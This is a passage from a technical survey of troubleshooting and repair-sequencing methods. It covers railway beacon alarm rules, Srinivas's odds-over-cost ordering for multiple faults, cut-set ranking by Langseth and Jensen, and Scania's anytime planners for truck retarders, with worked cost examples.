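A test can also be wrong. An intermittent fault may be absent during the test and return later, so a device that passes may still be faulty. *Cost-effective Inspection and Maintenance Rule for Train Control Beacons* (Dersin and Lousth, 2026) studies this problem on the French railways, where more than 100,000 trackside beacons help enforce speed limits and stop signals. Passing trains read the beacons and raise an alarm when communication fails, so every train provides a free but unreliable test.

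In their model, a beacon can be working, failing intermittently or completely failed, and a train's equipment can be working or faulty. They give the following example probabilities of an alarm.

| Beacon | Working train | Faulty train |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Failing intermittently | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Completely failed | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Suppose a technician has tried to repair an intermittent fault and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it remains. If a working train then passes without an alarm, the probability falls only to 0.5 × 0.50 / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.99), or about 34 per cent. It takes five such trains to bring it below 5 per cent. For a complete failure, two trains are enough to bring it to 1 per cent.

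This calculation assumes that the trains' results are independent once we know the beacon's condition. But Dersin and Lousth note that intermittent failures often depend on vibration or temperature. If a beacon fails only in hot weather, five trains on a cool morning may provide little more evidence than one.

### One alarm or two

False alarms create the opposite problem, because sending someone to a working beacon is expensive. Under the current rule, a beacon needs at least two alarms in a day before the railway sends anyone. Dersin and Lousth ask how many alarms would be best, using a simpler model in which a beacon either works or has failed. If trains pass at intervals of i and each detects a failure with probability d, the average time until the p-th alarm is

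i · (p/d − ½).

With a train every hour and d = 0.8, the first alarm comes after 45 minutes on average and the second after 2 hours. Requiring both alarms on the same day lengthens the delay on quiet lines. If two trains pass each day, both detect the failure on only 64 per cent of days.

Dersin and Lousth compare acting on the first alarm with waiting for alarms from two successive trains. If a beacon's condition rarely changes between one train and the next, their cost formulas reduce to a simple condition. Let D be the fraction of time the beacon works, f the probability of a false alarm, V the cost of an unnecessary visit, F the cost of leaving a failed beacon in place when a train passes, and R the cost of dealing with a real failure. Waiting for a second alarm is cheaper when

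D · f(1 − f) · V > (1 − D) · d(1 − d) · (F − R).

The left-hand side is the saving from fewer unnecessary visits, and the right-hand side is the extra cost of reacting later to real failures. For example, if D = 0.976, f = 0.05, d = 0.8, V = 1 and R = 2, waiting is cheaper when F is below about 14.

The paper's examples show the same pattern. With R = 2, waiting for two alarms is cheaper when F is 2.1, and acting on the first is cheaper when F is 100. These costs are illustrative, and the comparison uses the same availability D for both rules, although waiting for a second alarm keeps failed beacons in service longer. Dersin and Lousth also stress that safety must come before cost.

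### A faulty beacon or a faulty train

Counting alarms ignores which train raised them. Suppose 2 per cent of beacons have failed completely, 2 per cent of trains are faulty, and there are no intermittent failures. With the alarm probabilities in the table, after a single alarm there is a 39 per cent chance that the beacon has failed and a 41 per cent chance that the train is faulty. If the same train then raises an alarm at another beacon, the chance that the train is faulty rises to 96 per cent, and the chance that the first beacon has failed drops to about 5 per cent.

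Dersin and Lousth extend this reasoning to a whole network with belief propagation, a method that repeatedly updates the probabilities for each beacon from those of the trains it has met, and for each train from those of the beacons it has met. Because trains share beacons, the network contains loops, which can make the method count the same alarm several times. In simulations with 100 beacons and 20 trains, a single observation could lead to a diagnosis that everything had failed. Stopping the updates once the changes fell below 0.01, usually after 8 to 15 rounds, prevented this.

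Dersin and Lousth report that, with this safeguard, the program could tell faulty beacons from faulty trains, but they give no error rates. SNCF, the French national railway company, is considering using the method on field data, where the quality of the records would be another difficulty.

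## A system with several faults or with backup parts

Most of the ordering rules above assume that exactly one part is faulty. That suits a printer in daily use, but a motorcycle that has stood in a shed all winter may have both a flat battery and stale fuel. Srinivas (2013), in *A polynomial algorithm for computing the optimal repair strategy in a system*, first published in 1995, allows any number of faults but assumes that the device works only if every part works and that parts fail independently. The mechanic repairs one part at a time, tests the device for free after each repair, and stops once the device works, since no faulty part then remains.

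### Odds instead of probabilities

Suppose a device has two parts. The first is faulty with probability 0.5 and costs 10 to repair, and the second is faulty with probability 0.3 and costs 5. The device is then broken with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. Once the mechanic knows it is broken, three cases are possible: only the first part is faulty, only the second is, or both are.

| Faulty parts | Probability | Cost if the first part comes first | Cost if the second part comes first |
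|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 0.54 | 10 | 15 |
| Only the second | 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 0.23 | 15 | 5 |
| Both | 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 0.23 | 15 | 15 |
| Expected cost | | 12.31 | 12.69 |

Fault probability divided by cost is 0.05 for the first part and 0.06 for the second, so a mechanic who sorted by this ratio would start with the second part and pay more on average. The ratio misleads because repairing a faulty part no longer guarantees that the device will work. If both parts are faulty, the total is 15 in either order, so the order matters only when a single part is faulty. Starting with the first part then costs less on average, because it is more than twice as likely as the second to be the only faulty one, while its repair costs exactly twice as much.

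The general rule comes from swapping neighbours, as in the single-fault proof. Let A and B be neighbours in a sequence, and let Q be the probability that all the parts after them work. The mechanic reaches a repair only if at least one of the parts not yet repaired is faulty. The two orders therefore contribute the following amounts to the expected cost:

A before B: CA · [1 − (1 − pA)(1 − pB)Q] + CB · [1 − (1 − pB)Q]

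B before A: CB · [1 − (1 − pA)(1 − pB)Q] + CA · [1 − (1 − pA)Q]

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves Q · [CA(1 − pA)pB − CB(1 − pB)pA]. A should come first when this is negative, which means

pA / ((1 − pA) · CA) > pB / ((1 − pB) · CB).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that the part is faulty, so the mechanic should repair parts in decreasing order of odds divided by cost. Q has no effect on the comparison, so sorting once gives the optimal order. In the example, the ratios are 0.100 for the first part and 0.086 for the second. Srinivas states the same rule with the ratio inverted, as increasing order of C(1 − p)/p. Johnson's 1956 rule for testing parts also uses this ratio, with p as the probability that a part works.

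For a device known to be broken, the expected cost of a sequence is

ECR = Σ Ck · [1 − (1 − pk)(1 − pk+1) … (1 − pn)] / [1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pn)].

A part that is certain to be faulty has infinite odds and comes first whatever its repair cost, because the mechanic will have to repair it anyway. For rare faults, the odds are almost equal to the probability (0.0101 for a probability of 0.01), so the two ratios nearly always give the same order.

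A single-fault model can also give the right order if its probabilities are calculated correctly. Given that exactly one of the two parts is faulty, the probabilities are 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7 and 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.3. Dividing by cost gives 0.07 and 0.06, so the first part comes first. This always works for independent parts with reliable repairs, because the chance that a part is the only faulty one is proportional to its odds of being faulty. Breese and Heckerman's shortcut of rescaling the fault probabilities to add up to one can fail. Here it gives 0.625 and 0.375, which lead to the wrong order.

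Even with the right order, the single-fault model underestimates the cost, giving 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 11.50 instead of 12.31. If a service call costs 12, a troubleshooter using the model would repair the parts, although calling for service immediately is cheaper.

### Inspections and subsystems

Srinivas also lets the mechanic inspect a part before deciding whether to repair it. As with a single fault, a part's position in the sequence depends on its inspection cost if it is inspected and on its replacement cost if it isn't.

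It is harder to decide which parts to inspect. Inspection is less useful late in the sequence, when the remaining parts are more likely to be faulty, but a part's position depends in turn on whether the mechanic inspects it. Srinivas's algorithm tries every combination, which means 2ⁿ sorts for n parts. To keep n small, it divides the device into subsystems and works upwards from the smallest:

1. Find the cheapest plan for repairing a faulty subsystem part by part.
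2. Compare this plan with replacing the whole subsystem, and keep the cheaper option.
3. Treat the subsystem as a single part at the next level up.

Srinivas's example is a car with an ignition system and a fuel system, which consists of a pump and a carburettor. Suppose the figures are as follows.

| Part | Probability of a fault | Inspection cost | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carburettor | 0.20 | 5 | 40 |
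| Fuel pump | 0.10 | 10 | 60 |
| Whole fuel system | 0.28 | 10 | 90 |
| Ignition | 0.20 | 5 | 30 |

If the fuel system is faulty, the best plan is to inspect the carburettor, replace it if necessary, and replace the pump if the system still does not work. This costs (5 × 0.28 + 40 × 0.20 + 60 × 0.10) / 0.28 = 55 on average, which is less than the 90 for a new fuel system. At the next level, the algorithm's plan is to inspect the fuel system first, repair it part by part if it is faulty, and replace the ignition if the car still will not start, at an expected cost of 60.47.

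A cheaper plan, costing 55.47, is to inspect the ignition first and replace it if it is faulty. If the car still does not start, the fuel system must be at fault, so the mechanic can begin repairing it without an inspection. The algorithm does not find this plan because it always replaces an uninspected subsystem as a whole, so its result is optimal only among plans that do the same.

The division into subsystems makes the method fast. Srinivas tested it on random devices, the largest with 3,125 parts in five levels. That device has 781 subsystems of five components each, and the algorithm tries 32 combinations of inspections for each subsystem. The calculation took about five seconds on a 1990s workstation. The time grows in proportion to the number of parts if the number of components per subsystem is fixed.

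*Exploiting System Hierarchy to Compute Repair Plans in Probabilistic Model-Based Diagnosis* (Srinivas and Horvitz, 1995) applies the same idea to a more general problem, in which a device counts as repaired when it gives the correct output for the input that exposed the fault. Solving the general problem takes much more computation.

### Faults with a common cause

The odds rule can fail when faults are linked. Suppose a machine has five parts, A to E, each of which costs 1 to repair, and the machine works only if all five do. A power surge causes 42 per cent of breakdowns and damages A and B. A water leak causes the rest, damaging only C and D in 38 per cent of breakdowns and C, D and E in 20 per cent. C and D are each faulty with probability 0.58, A and B with probability 0.42, and E with probability 0.20, so the odds rule gives the order C, D, A, B, E. The expected cost of this order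 is 0.38 × 2 + 0.42 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.44. Moving A and B to the front reduces it to 3.36.

Srinivas suggests improving such an order by swapping neighbours for as long as this lowers the expected cost. Each comparison takes two calculations in the Bayesian network. Srinivas leaves open whether the result is always optimal, but the example shows that it is not. Swapping D and A raises the cost to 3.82, because the mechanic must then repair three parts to deal with the smaller leak. Swapping B and E raises it to 3.66, and the other two swaps make no difference. The search therefore stops at 3.44, although moving A and B as a pair would reach the better order.

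An exact method that solves each remaining problem only once still needs about n · 2ⁿ calculations in the network for a system of n parts, or about 21 million for 20 parts. Srinivas doubted that anyone could do better without assuming more about how the faults are linked.

### What counts as fixed

Lín proves that with linked faults, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a plan within any factor below 4 of the optimum unless P equals NP. The same limit holds for overlapping repairs. The proof adapts an idea that Lín credits to Vomlelová, who had already shown that the problem is NP-hard. The proof turns min-sum set cover into a device with linked faults. Each set becomes a fault with its own repair. Each element becomes a possible cause of the breakdown, and that cause produces every fault whose set contains the element.

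In Lín's illustration, the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, so cause 2 produces all three faults at once. In min-sum set cover, whichever of these sets comes first covers element 2. The expected costs of set cover and troubleshooting therefore match only if repairing any one of the three faults makes the device work, but in Srinivas's model, the mechanic would have to repair all three.

If the device needs every part and the model lists the possible causes, each cause can be treated as a job of zero length that must wait for all the repairs it requires. This is the scheduling problem with predecessors from the discussion of covers, for which Happach and colleagues report a factor-2 guarantee. The limit of 4 therefore cannot apply to such devices unless P equals NP.

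Finding the best repair order is still NP-hard when parts can fail together, even if every repair costs 1 and each breakdown involves only one or two faulty parts. A session with two faults ends at the later of their positions in the order, which equals half the sum of the two positions plus half the distance between them. We can choose the probabilities of the single faults so that the single-fault sessions and these half-sums together add the same expected cost in every order. The best order is then the one with the shortest total distance between parts that fail together. Finding it is the optimal linear arrangement problem, a standard NP-hard problem about placing the points of a graph along a line.

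Troubleshooting independent faults is also hard if the repairs overlap. Vomlelová and Vomlel prove this with the same collections of triples they use for a single fault. In their proof, "fixed" means that no fault is left, as it does for Srinivas. Graph matching also solves their easy case when the faults are independent.

These results do not depend on probabilities being hard to calculate in a large network, and Lín points out that the calculations are easy in the network built for the proof. In practice, modelling several faults is a separate problem, and Ottosen wrote in 2012 that no completely general and sound model existed. A network with a separate variable for each fault leaves open the possibility that nothing is wrong, which contradicts the user's report. An extra variable can require at least one fault to be present, but it needs an arrow from every fault. For the 22 faults of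 the full light-print model, its table would cover more than four million combinations. Srinivas avoids this table because, when the parts are independent, the probability of at least one fault can be calculated from a simple product.

### Backup parts and cut sets

Lín's assumption that one repair is enough fits a device with backup parts. The Aalborg master's thesis *Beregning af sekvenser af reparationshandlinger til troubleshooting i domæner med afhængige fejl* (Andersen and Hahn, 2001) uses computer networks as its example. If a central server fails, a backup server takes over, so users notice nothing until both are down.

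Reliability engineers describe such systems by their minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of parts that stops the system if they all fail, but not if any one of them still works. Suppose an office loses its email if the network switch fails, or if both the main and the backup mail server fail. The minimal cut sets are {switch} and {main server, backup server}. In a device without backups, such as Srinivas's, every minimal cut set contains a single part.

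Langseth and Jensen extend troubleshooting to coherent systems, in which repairing a part can never make the system worse. They assume that exactly one cut set has failed when the session starts. This applies the single-fault assumption to groups of parts, so several parts can be faulty at once. If two cut sets have failed, their method still repairs the system but may cost more than necessary.

The session ends when the system works again, even if a backup is still broken. A mechanic who finds a faulty part may therefore do better to leave it and fix another part in the same cut set that is cheaper to repair. This lowers the cost of the current breakdown but leaves the office with only one working mail server. Future breakdowns matter more in problems like the one in *Optimal inspection and repair of renewable coherent systems with independent components* (1994), where the system earns revenue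 while it works.

### Ranking repairs by importance

To rank the repairs, Langseth and Jensen adapt a measure from reliability engineering. The Vesely-Fussell importance of a part is the probability that at least one cut set containing it has failed, given that the system has failed. If a repair addresses one part and does not always succeed, then

P(repair restores the system) = importance of the part × P(repair succeeds | part is faulty).

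An action's efficiency is its chance of success divided by its cost. If the action can repair several parts, its chance of success is the sum, over all cut sets, of the probability that the set has failed times the probability that the action repairs at least one part in the set.

Suppose that when the office loses its email, both servers are down with probability 0.8 and the switch has failed with probability 0.2.

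| Repair | Importance | Chance of repairing a faulty part | Cost | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main server | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.040 |
| Backup server | 0.8 | 0.9 | 19 | 0.038 |
| Switch | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 0.020 |

The updating P-over-C rule starts with the main server. If that repair fails, the probability that the fault is in the servers drops from 0.8 to 0.67, and repairing the switch becomes slightly more efficient than repairing the backup server. The rule therefore gives the order main server, switch, backup server, with an expected cost of 10 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 19 = 23.60. The order backup server, switch, main server has a lower expected cost of 19 + 0.28 × 10 + 0.08 × 10 = 22.60. The backup server repair is more reliable than the main server repair, so if it fails, the fault is probably in the switch, and the technician seldom needs a third repair.

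These updates assume that a failed repair is bad luck. If it is instead a sign of clumsiness, it should also lower the chance that the same person's next repair will succeed. Langseth and Jensen therefore suggest separate models for novices and experts.

### Where the ranking is exact

If there are no backup parts and each part has its own repair, the ranking is the ordinary P-over-C rule and gives an optimal sequence. If there are backup parts, the updating rule is optimal when the cut sets share no parts, each part has its own repair and every repair succeeds. Only the cheapest repair in each cut set then matters, so the problem reduces to basic troubleshooting.

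The result for backups can fail when repairs are unreliable, as in the email example, or when parts are shared. In a shared-parts example from Langseth and Jensen, where repairs are perfect and each costs 1, sorting once gives an expected cost of 1.58 and updating gives 1.53, while the optimum is 1.47. The updating rule still stays within a factor of 4 of the optimum, because a failed cut set is equivalent to a single fault that several actions can cure.

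To do better, Langseth and Jensen account for what the technician learns when a repair fails. From each repair's cost, they subtract the probability that it fails times the amount that knowing about the failure would save on later repairs. In the email example, if repairing the backup server fails, the technician knows to try the switch before the main server, which saves 5.71 on average. The failure has probability 0.28, so the adjusted cost is 19 − 0.28 × 5.71 = 17.40, and the efficiency rises to 0.0414. The same adjustment raises the main server's efficiency only to 0.0408, so the method now puts the backup server first and finds the optimal order.

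The exact saving is usually too hard to compute because it requires the best order of all the remaining repairs, so the method estimates it from a greedy order. It then moves later repairs forward whenever this lowers the expected cost. This search must start from a sequence other than the updating rule's, which it could never improve. Moving a repair forward amounts to a series of swaps between neighbours, and at each of those points the updating rule has already chosen the more efficient repair.

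Langseth and Jensen compared this search with the updating rule on three systems, using 500 random sets of costs and probabilities for each. Every repair had at least a 90 per cent chance of success.

| System | Runs in which the updating rule was worse | Average extra cost in those runs | Largest extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 actions, 4 cut sets | 8.2% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| 6 actions, 4 cut sets | 4.0% | 4.9% | 9.2% |
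| 25 actions, 20 cut sets | 9.4% | 4.2% | 8.2% |

They conclude that the updating rule fails fairly often and that the extra cost may be considerable. But the extra cost averages less than 0.4 per cent over all the runs. On the largest system, the search did worse than the updating rule in 1.2 per cent of runs, by up to 2.1 per cent. The comparison does not show how far either method was from the optimum.

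Andersen and Hahn also found that ranking repairs by simple efficiency gave good sequences in almost all their tests. The extra weight they devised for overlapping repairs was useless by itself, but combining the two rankings helped on the models where efficiency alone was not enough.

### Questions about symptoms and settings

Langseth and Jensen distinguish two kinds of question. A symptom question, such as whether a test page prints correctly, gives evidence about which cut set has failed. The program can update the probability of each cut set by applying Bayes' rule once, as it does after a failed repair.

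A configuration question asks about the system's surroundings, such as the user's operating system. The answer changes how likely individual parts are to be faulty. For example, a computer running Linux cannot have a faulty Windows driver. The answer may also change the likely answers to other configuration questions, so the program has to recalculate the whole network. This can take time exponential in the number of parts, but the program needs to do it only after receiving an answer, not while deciding whether to ask. It can also recalculate while the user is busy with a repair. Because users may not know their own settings, the model treats the true setting and the reported one as separate variables.

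The experiments with questions used nine models from the printer project, whose original method covered only devices without backup parts. Without questions, the updating rule cost an average of 59 per cent more than the optimal strategy. Adding questions by the myopic rule reduced the excess to 21.5 per cent. Also considering whether to postpone each question reduced it to 2.5 per cent.

The middle figure is doubtful. On two of the models, the myopic rule had a higher expected cost than asking no questions (205.54 against 155.10 on one of them). This should be impossible, because the rule selects a question only if the answer is expected to save more on the remaining repairs than the question costs. The program that produced these figures probably departed from the rule, so the figures may exaggerate the benefit of considering postponement.

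## Scania trucks, where costs depend on what has been taken apart

A mechanic repairing a truck may have to tilt the cab and remove several parts to reach the one that needs work, then put everything back to find out whether the repair helped. If it didn't, the mechanic has to take the truck apart again. Several parts may be faulty at once, and some faults cause others. Troubleshooting a truck therefore involves postponed tests, questions and linked faults, each of which can make the problem NP-hard.

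Researchers at the Swedish truck maker Scania and Linköping University began publishing methods for this problem in 2008. A truck's electronic control units store trouble codes when something goes wrong, but one fault can set off several codes, and different faults can set off the same one. Warnquist (2011), in *Computer-Assisted Troubleshooting for Efficient Off-board Diagnosis*, gives the example of a climate control system that fails to keep the cab at the right temperature, which may be the fault of the control unit or a temperature sensor. A mechanic might replace the control unit first because that is quicker, but the unit is expensive, so it could be better to start with the sensor.

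### How the truck's state changes the cost

A 2008 paper by Warnquist, Nyberg and Säby, *Troubleshooting when Action Costs are Dependent with Application to a Truck Engine*, distinguishes between which parts of a truck are faulty and which have been removed. The mechanic can't see directly which part is faulty, but can always see which parts have been removed. The paper compares this to changing the inner tube of a bicycle, where the wheel and tyre have to come off first. Removing them takes time, but it doesn't mean they are faulty.

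Later papers call each removable part an assembly element. An element is either assembled or disassembled, and a graph without loops shows which elements block others. The mechanic can remove an element only when everything above it in the graph has been removed, and can refit it only when everything below it is back in place.

An action then has three properties:

- Its preconditions state which elements must be on or off.
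- Its base cost covers the time and materials for the action itself.
- Its effects are to repair a component, make an observation, remove or refit an element, or run the system. One action can have several effects.

This is more flexible than a cost cluster, because covers can go on and off repeatedly and reaching a part can require removing several elements.

Warnquist illustrates the model with a small oil system. A pump sends oil through a pipe, a gasket joins this pipe to a smaller one, and a sensor raises an alarm when the pressure is low. An outer casing covers the pump and the pipes.

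| Action | Base cost | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the pump | 10 | casing off |
| Repair the pump | 150 | casing off |
| Replace the gasket | 15 | small pipe off |
| Replace the pressure sensor | 100 | none |
| Check the oil level | 10 | small pipe on |
| Fill the oil | 20 | small pipe on |
| Test the system | 40 | casing on |
| Remove or refit the casing | 25 each way | small pipe on |
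| Remove or refit the small pipe | 40 each way | casing off |

A new gasket has a base cost of 15. But if the machine starts fully assembled and must be reassembled afterwards, the whole job costs 25 + 40 + 15 + 40 + 25 = 145. Repairing the pump under the same conditions costs 200. Doing both jobs together costs 295 instead of 345, because the casing comes off only once.

Suppose the alarm is on and the oil level is normal. With Warnquist's probabilities, the pump is faulty with probability 0.20 and the sensor with probability 0.80, with a very small chance that both are. One plan is to remove the casing and inspect the pump. If the pump is fine, the mechanic replaces the sensor and refits the casing. If it is faulty, the mechanic repairs it, refits the casing and tests the system, because there is still a 0.4 per cent chance that the sensor is faulty too. The expected cost is

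25 + 10 + 0.2002 × (150 + 25 + 40 + 0.004 × 100) + 0.7998 × (100 + 25) = 178.1.

Another plan is to replace the sensor, test the system, and repair the pump only if the alarm is still on. Its expected cost is 100 + 40 + 0.2002 × 200 = 180.0, so the first plan is slightly better.

The cheaper first step depends on the casing. If removing and refitting it cost 30 each, starting with the sensor would be cheaper, at 182.0 against 188.1. If the casing were already off, inspecting the pump first would be much cheaper, at 158.1 against 212.0. The fault probabilities are the same in both cases, so a ranking based only on probabilities and base costs cannot always give the right first step.

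### Leaving out the disassembly steps

Warnquist combines each repair or observation with the removal and refitting steps it requires, which leaves the planner far fewer plans to search than if it chose each step separately. From the fully assembled state, "replace the gasket" is a composite action that removes the casing and the pipe, then replaces the gasket, at a cost of 80. If the casing is already off, the same action costs 55.

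The planner now has to choose only among repairs, observations and tests. Warnquist proves that this restriction never rules out the cheapest plan, because a mechanic can always postpone removing or refitting a part until a repair or observation requires it.

### The retarder

The group's main test case is the retarder, an auxiliary brake that slows a truck without using its ordinary brakes. Oil flows through a rotor driven by the propeller shaft, and the friction turns the truck's motion into heat, which the cooling system removes. At full effect and high engine speed, a retarder can produce as much torque as the engine. Retarders are hard to troubleshoot because they combine mechanical, hydraulic and electronic parts.

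*Anytime Near-Optimal Troubleshooting Applied to an Auxiliary Truck Braking System* (Warnquist, Pernestål and Nyberg, 2009) models the braking system with 22 components, 23 observations and 70 actions. Each component is a set of parts that mechanics always repair together. Replacing the oil pressure sensor has a base cost of 175, but the mechanic must first drain the retarder oil and remove the oil cooler. Whenever the mechanic removes the noise shield under the retarder, for whatever reason, they also see at no extra cost whether there is oil on the shield.

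The model also allows for human error. A driver's complaint of uncontrollable braking may lead the mechanic to notice the same symptom on a test drive, so the network has an arrow from the driver's complaint to the mechanic's observation. A leak from the air tube is easy to confuse with a leak from the air valves, so the mechanic can report either leak as "sure" or "ambiguous".

Warnquist's 2011 version has 20 components, 25 observations, 68 actions and 13 assembly elements. Besides ordinary parts, the assembly elements include whether the truck is inside the workshop, since it must be outside for a test drive, and whether the cab is tilted.

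### A repair without a test

The troubleshooter has a diagnoser, which works out the probabilities of the faults, and a planner, which uses them to choose the next step. In basic troubleshooting, a free test follows every repair, so the diagnoser learns from each one. With the trucks, the mechanic may make a repair and carry on without knowing whether it helped.

Also in 2009, Pernestål, Warnquist and Nyberg explained in *Modeling and Troubleshooting with Interventions Applied to an Auxiliary Truck Braking System* why repairing a part is different from finding that it works. In the retarder, bad oil can break a gasket while the truck is running. Suppose the oil is bad with probability 0.3, and the gasket is broken with probability 0.5 if the oil is bad and 0.1 if it is good. The probability that the gasket is broken is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. If the mechanic finds that the oil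 is good, the probability falls to 0.1. But if the mechanic changes the oil without checking it, the probability stays at 0.22, because new oil can't mend a gasket that the old oil has already broken.

To handle this, the diagnoser keeps a probability for each combination of faults. A repair moves the probability of every combination that includes the repaired fault to the same combination without it. In the example, changing the oil moves the 0.15 for "bad oil and broken gasket" to "broken gasket only", which already had 0.07. The Bayesian network also has to change, because new oil has no connection with the gasket until the truck runs again. After each repair, the diagnoser therefore does the following:

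1. It moves the probabilities as described.
2. It records in the network that the repaired component works.
3. It removes all arrows between this component and other components.
4. It deletes the results of observations that depend on this component, so that the mechanic can make them again.

Unlike a persistence network, this method needs only one copy of the variables. The altered network can't be used for every query about the truck, but Pernestål and colleagues show that it correctly gives the probabilities the planner needs, which are always those of an observation's result given the present condition of all the components.

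The method assumes that the effects of a repair show up quickly. Pernestål's *Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis with Automotive Applications* (2009) introduced a more general network that changes over time and distinguishes immediate effects from delayed ones. In the oil system, for example, low pressure sets off the alarm at once, but a leak becomes visible only after the machine has run. If the mechanic replaces the gasket and checks for a leak before running the machine, any oil on the outside leaked past the old gasket.

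Such a network grows with every event, which slows the calculations. Warnquist replaces it with a fixed network that needs only the probabilities of the faults when the truck last ran and a list of the repairs since then. An earlier simplification was exact only if the mechanic ran the truck between any two repairs. Warnquist's is also exact when the mechanic makes several repairs in a row, which is often cheapest when reassembly is expensive.

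The number of fault combinations remains a problem, since 22 components allow more than four million. The 2009 diagnoser ignores combinations of four or more faults, which leaves 1,794, and the planner keeps only the most probable of these. The researchers warn that this would not work for larger systems.

### Two bounds on the remaining cost

The planner searches a graph that alternates between choices and outcomes, as AO∗ does for printers. Each choice node now contains the fault probabilities and the assembly state. A branch ends when the truck is certain to have no faults, and its cost includes reassembling whatever is still apart.

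Two estimates of the remaining cost guide the search. The lower bound is the known-fault bound from the printer searches, with disassembly and reassembly included:

lower bound = Σ P(combination of faults) · cost of repairing it and reassembling.

Suppose the oil system's alarm is on but nobody has checked the oil. The most likely explanations are a faulty sensor (probability 0.50, cost 100), low oil for an unknown reason (0.25, cost 20), a faulty pump (0.12, cost 200), and a leaking gasket that has caused low oil (0.12, cost 165). Together with some much rarer combinations, these give a lower bound of 100.9 on the expected cost.

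Warnquist tightens this bound by adding a minimum cost for finding the fault. A yes-or-no observation can remove at most one bit of uncertainty, and the cheapest observation costs 10. Repairs also remove some uncertainty, leaving about 0.65 bits for observations to remove. Including the minimum cost of those observations raises the lower bound to 107.3.

The upper bound is the expected cost of a simple plan that always works. The mechanic goes through the components in a fixed order, checks each one if possible, repairs it if necessary, and tests the system after each repair. The plan ranks components by their probability of being faulty divided by the cost of checking them, a rule that Warnquist adapts from Heckerman and colleagues to allow for disassembly and several faults. In the example, the mechanic checks the oil first, then replaces the sensor, inspects the pump and replaces the gasket.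 This plan has an expected cost of 199.7, so the expected cost of the best plan is between 107.3 and 199.7.

As the search continues, the bounds move closer together, and the planner discards any option whose lower bound is above another option's upper bound. The planner also uses the bounds to decide where to search next. It multiplies the gap between each unfinished branch's bounds by the probability of reaching that branch, then extends the branch with the highest result. Warnquist and colleagues report that this was much faster than choosing a branch arbitrarily.

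### Planning while the mechanic waits

Like the AO∗ search for printers, the group's planners can recommend a step before they finish searching and keep searching while the mechanic carries it out. They are anytime planners, so extra time can improve the plan. Planning adds to the cost of the repair only while the mechanic waits. When interrupted, the 2009 planner uses the upper bounds for unfinished branches and recommends the first step of the best plan.

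Warnquist's 2011 planner, Iterative Bounding LAO∗, also gives a limit on how far its plan can be from the optimum. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the gap between the upper and lower bounds for the current state, and set a slightly smaller gap as the target.
2. Extend the most promising plan at the unfinished branches that contribute most to the gap.
3. Pass the new bounds back to the start, and repeat step 2 until the gap reaches the target.
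4. Set a smaller target and continue until the mechanic asks for a recommendation.

If the upper bound is 1,050 and the lower bound is 1,000, the current plan costs at most 5 per cent more than the best one. The mechanic can watch the gap and decide whether waiting is worthwhile. A large gap means a better plan may exist, but doesn't guarantee one.

The planner can also temporarily raise the lower bounds of unexplored branches, so that it finishes a good plan before looking at many alternatives. It raises them by less as the target gap shrinks. In *Planning as Heuristic Search for Incremental Fault Diagnosis and Repair*, Warnquist, Kvarnström and Doherty save time by using a simplified model of the truck to predict the results of future steps. They use the full model to update the probabilities after each real step.

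### The fuel injection system

The simpler 2008 planner searched one branch at a time and ranked the options by their lower bound plus a penalty for uncertainty, which the researchers estimated from problems with known solutions. On a model of a truck's fuel injection system, it found the optimal plan, on average, among the first two branches it tried. The researchers could therefore limit the search to a few branches at each choice and look further ahead.

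Warnquist and colleagues compared this planner with Breese and Heckerman's method in simulated repairs. In each experiment they gave the system a particular fault, drew test results at random from the model, and added up the costs until the system was verified to be fault-free. On average, the new planner's cost was 32 per cent lower.

The new planner saved the most on faults that were hard to tell apart. When reassembly was expensive, it chose to repair several suspected parts before reassembling the truck, even though some of them probably worked. Mechanics sometimes do the same. Breese and Heckerman's method checks after each repair, so it cannot choose such a plan.

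The 32 per cent saving may not hold for an ordinary mix of trucks, because each experiment used a different fault and the paper doesn't say whether the average gave more weight to common faults. The comparison also favoured the new planner, because the older method assumes that a step costs the same whatever the mechanic has already done.

### Seconds of planning on the retarder

The 2009 experiments measured how long the planner needed. In one representative case, Warnquist and colleagues found the optimal plan for the retarder in 75 seconds, but the plans the planner returned when interrupted stopped improving after 30 seconds. In a separate test, Pernestål and colleagues needed 620 seconds to guarantee an optimal plan, although the plans converged after 60 seconds.

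The planner often finds a good plan long before it can prove that no other plan is better. It can find the plan by searching only one set of steps well, but for the proof it has to raise the lower bounds on the expected cost of all the alternatives.

Warnquist tested the 2011 planner more thoroughly. Ten facts about the retarder are available when a truck arrives, such as trouble codes and the driver's complaints. Each is either present or absent, which gives 1,024 possible starting points. Warnquist used the 56 most likely ones, which account for 99 per cent of cases with a fault. A problem counted as solved when the planner had proved its plan was within 0.1 per cent of the optimum.

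The experiment compared the planner with two methods that look only a step or two ahead. Sun and Weld's 1993 method estimates the remaining cost by adding a charge for uncertainty to the cost of repairing the known faults. Langseth and Jensen's method was used with Warnquist's upper bound in place of its original cost estimate. The table gives the average expected cost of repair for each method.

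| Difficulty | Problems | Average planning time (s) | Best known plan | Planner, 1 s per step | Langseth and Jensen | Sun and Weld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 12 | 0.01 | 1,098.0 | 1,098.0 | 1,125.2 | 1,189.4 |
| Easy | 12 | 0.20 | 1,146.8 | 1,146.8 | 1,178.6 | 1,296.2 |
| Intermediate | 11 | 4.04 | 1,342.5 | 1,342.7 | 1,381.9 | 1,734.2 |
| Hard | 10 | 33.08 | 1,559.0 | 1,561.3 | 1,626.4 | 2,176.2 |
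| Very hard | 11 | 337.42 | 1,846.1 | 1,854.1 | 1,908.0 | 2,949.8 |

With one second of planning before each step, the average cost was at most 0.5 per cent above that of the best known plans, and with ten seconds it was at most 0.03 per cent above. The best known plans for the very hard problems may not be optimal, because the planner ran out of memory on two of the 11. The proven lower bound for this group is 1,822.4, so even the ten-second results could be up to 1.3 per cent above the true minimum.

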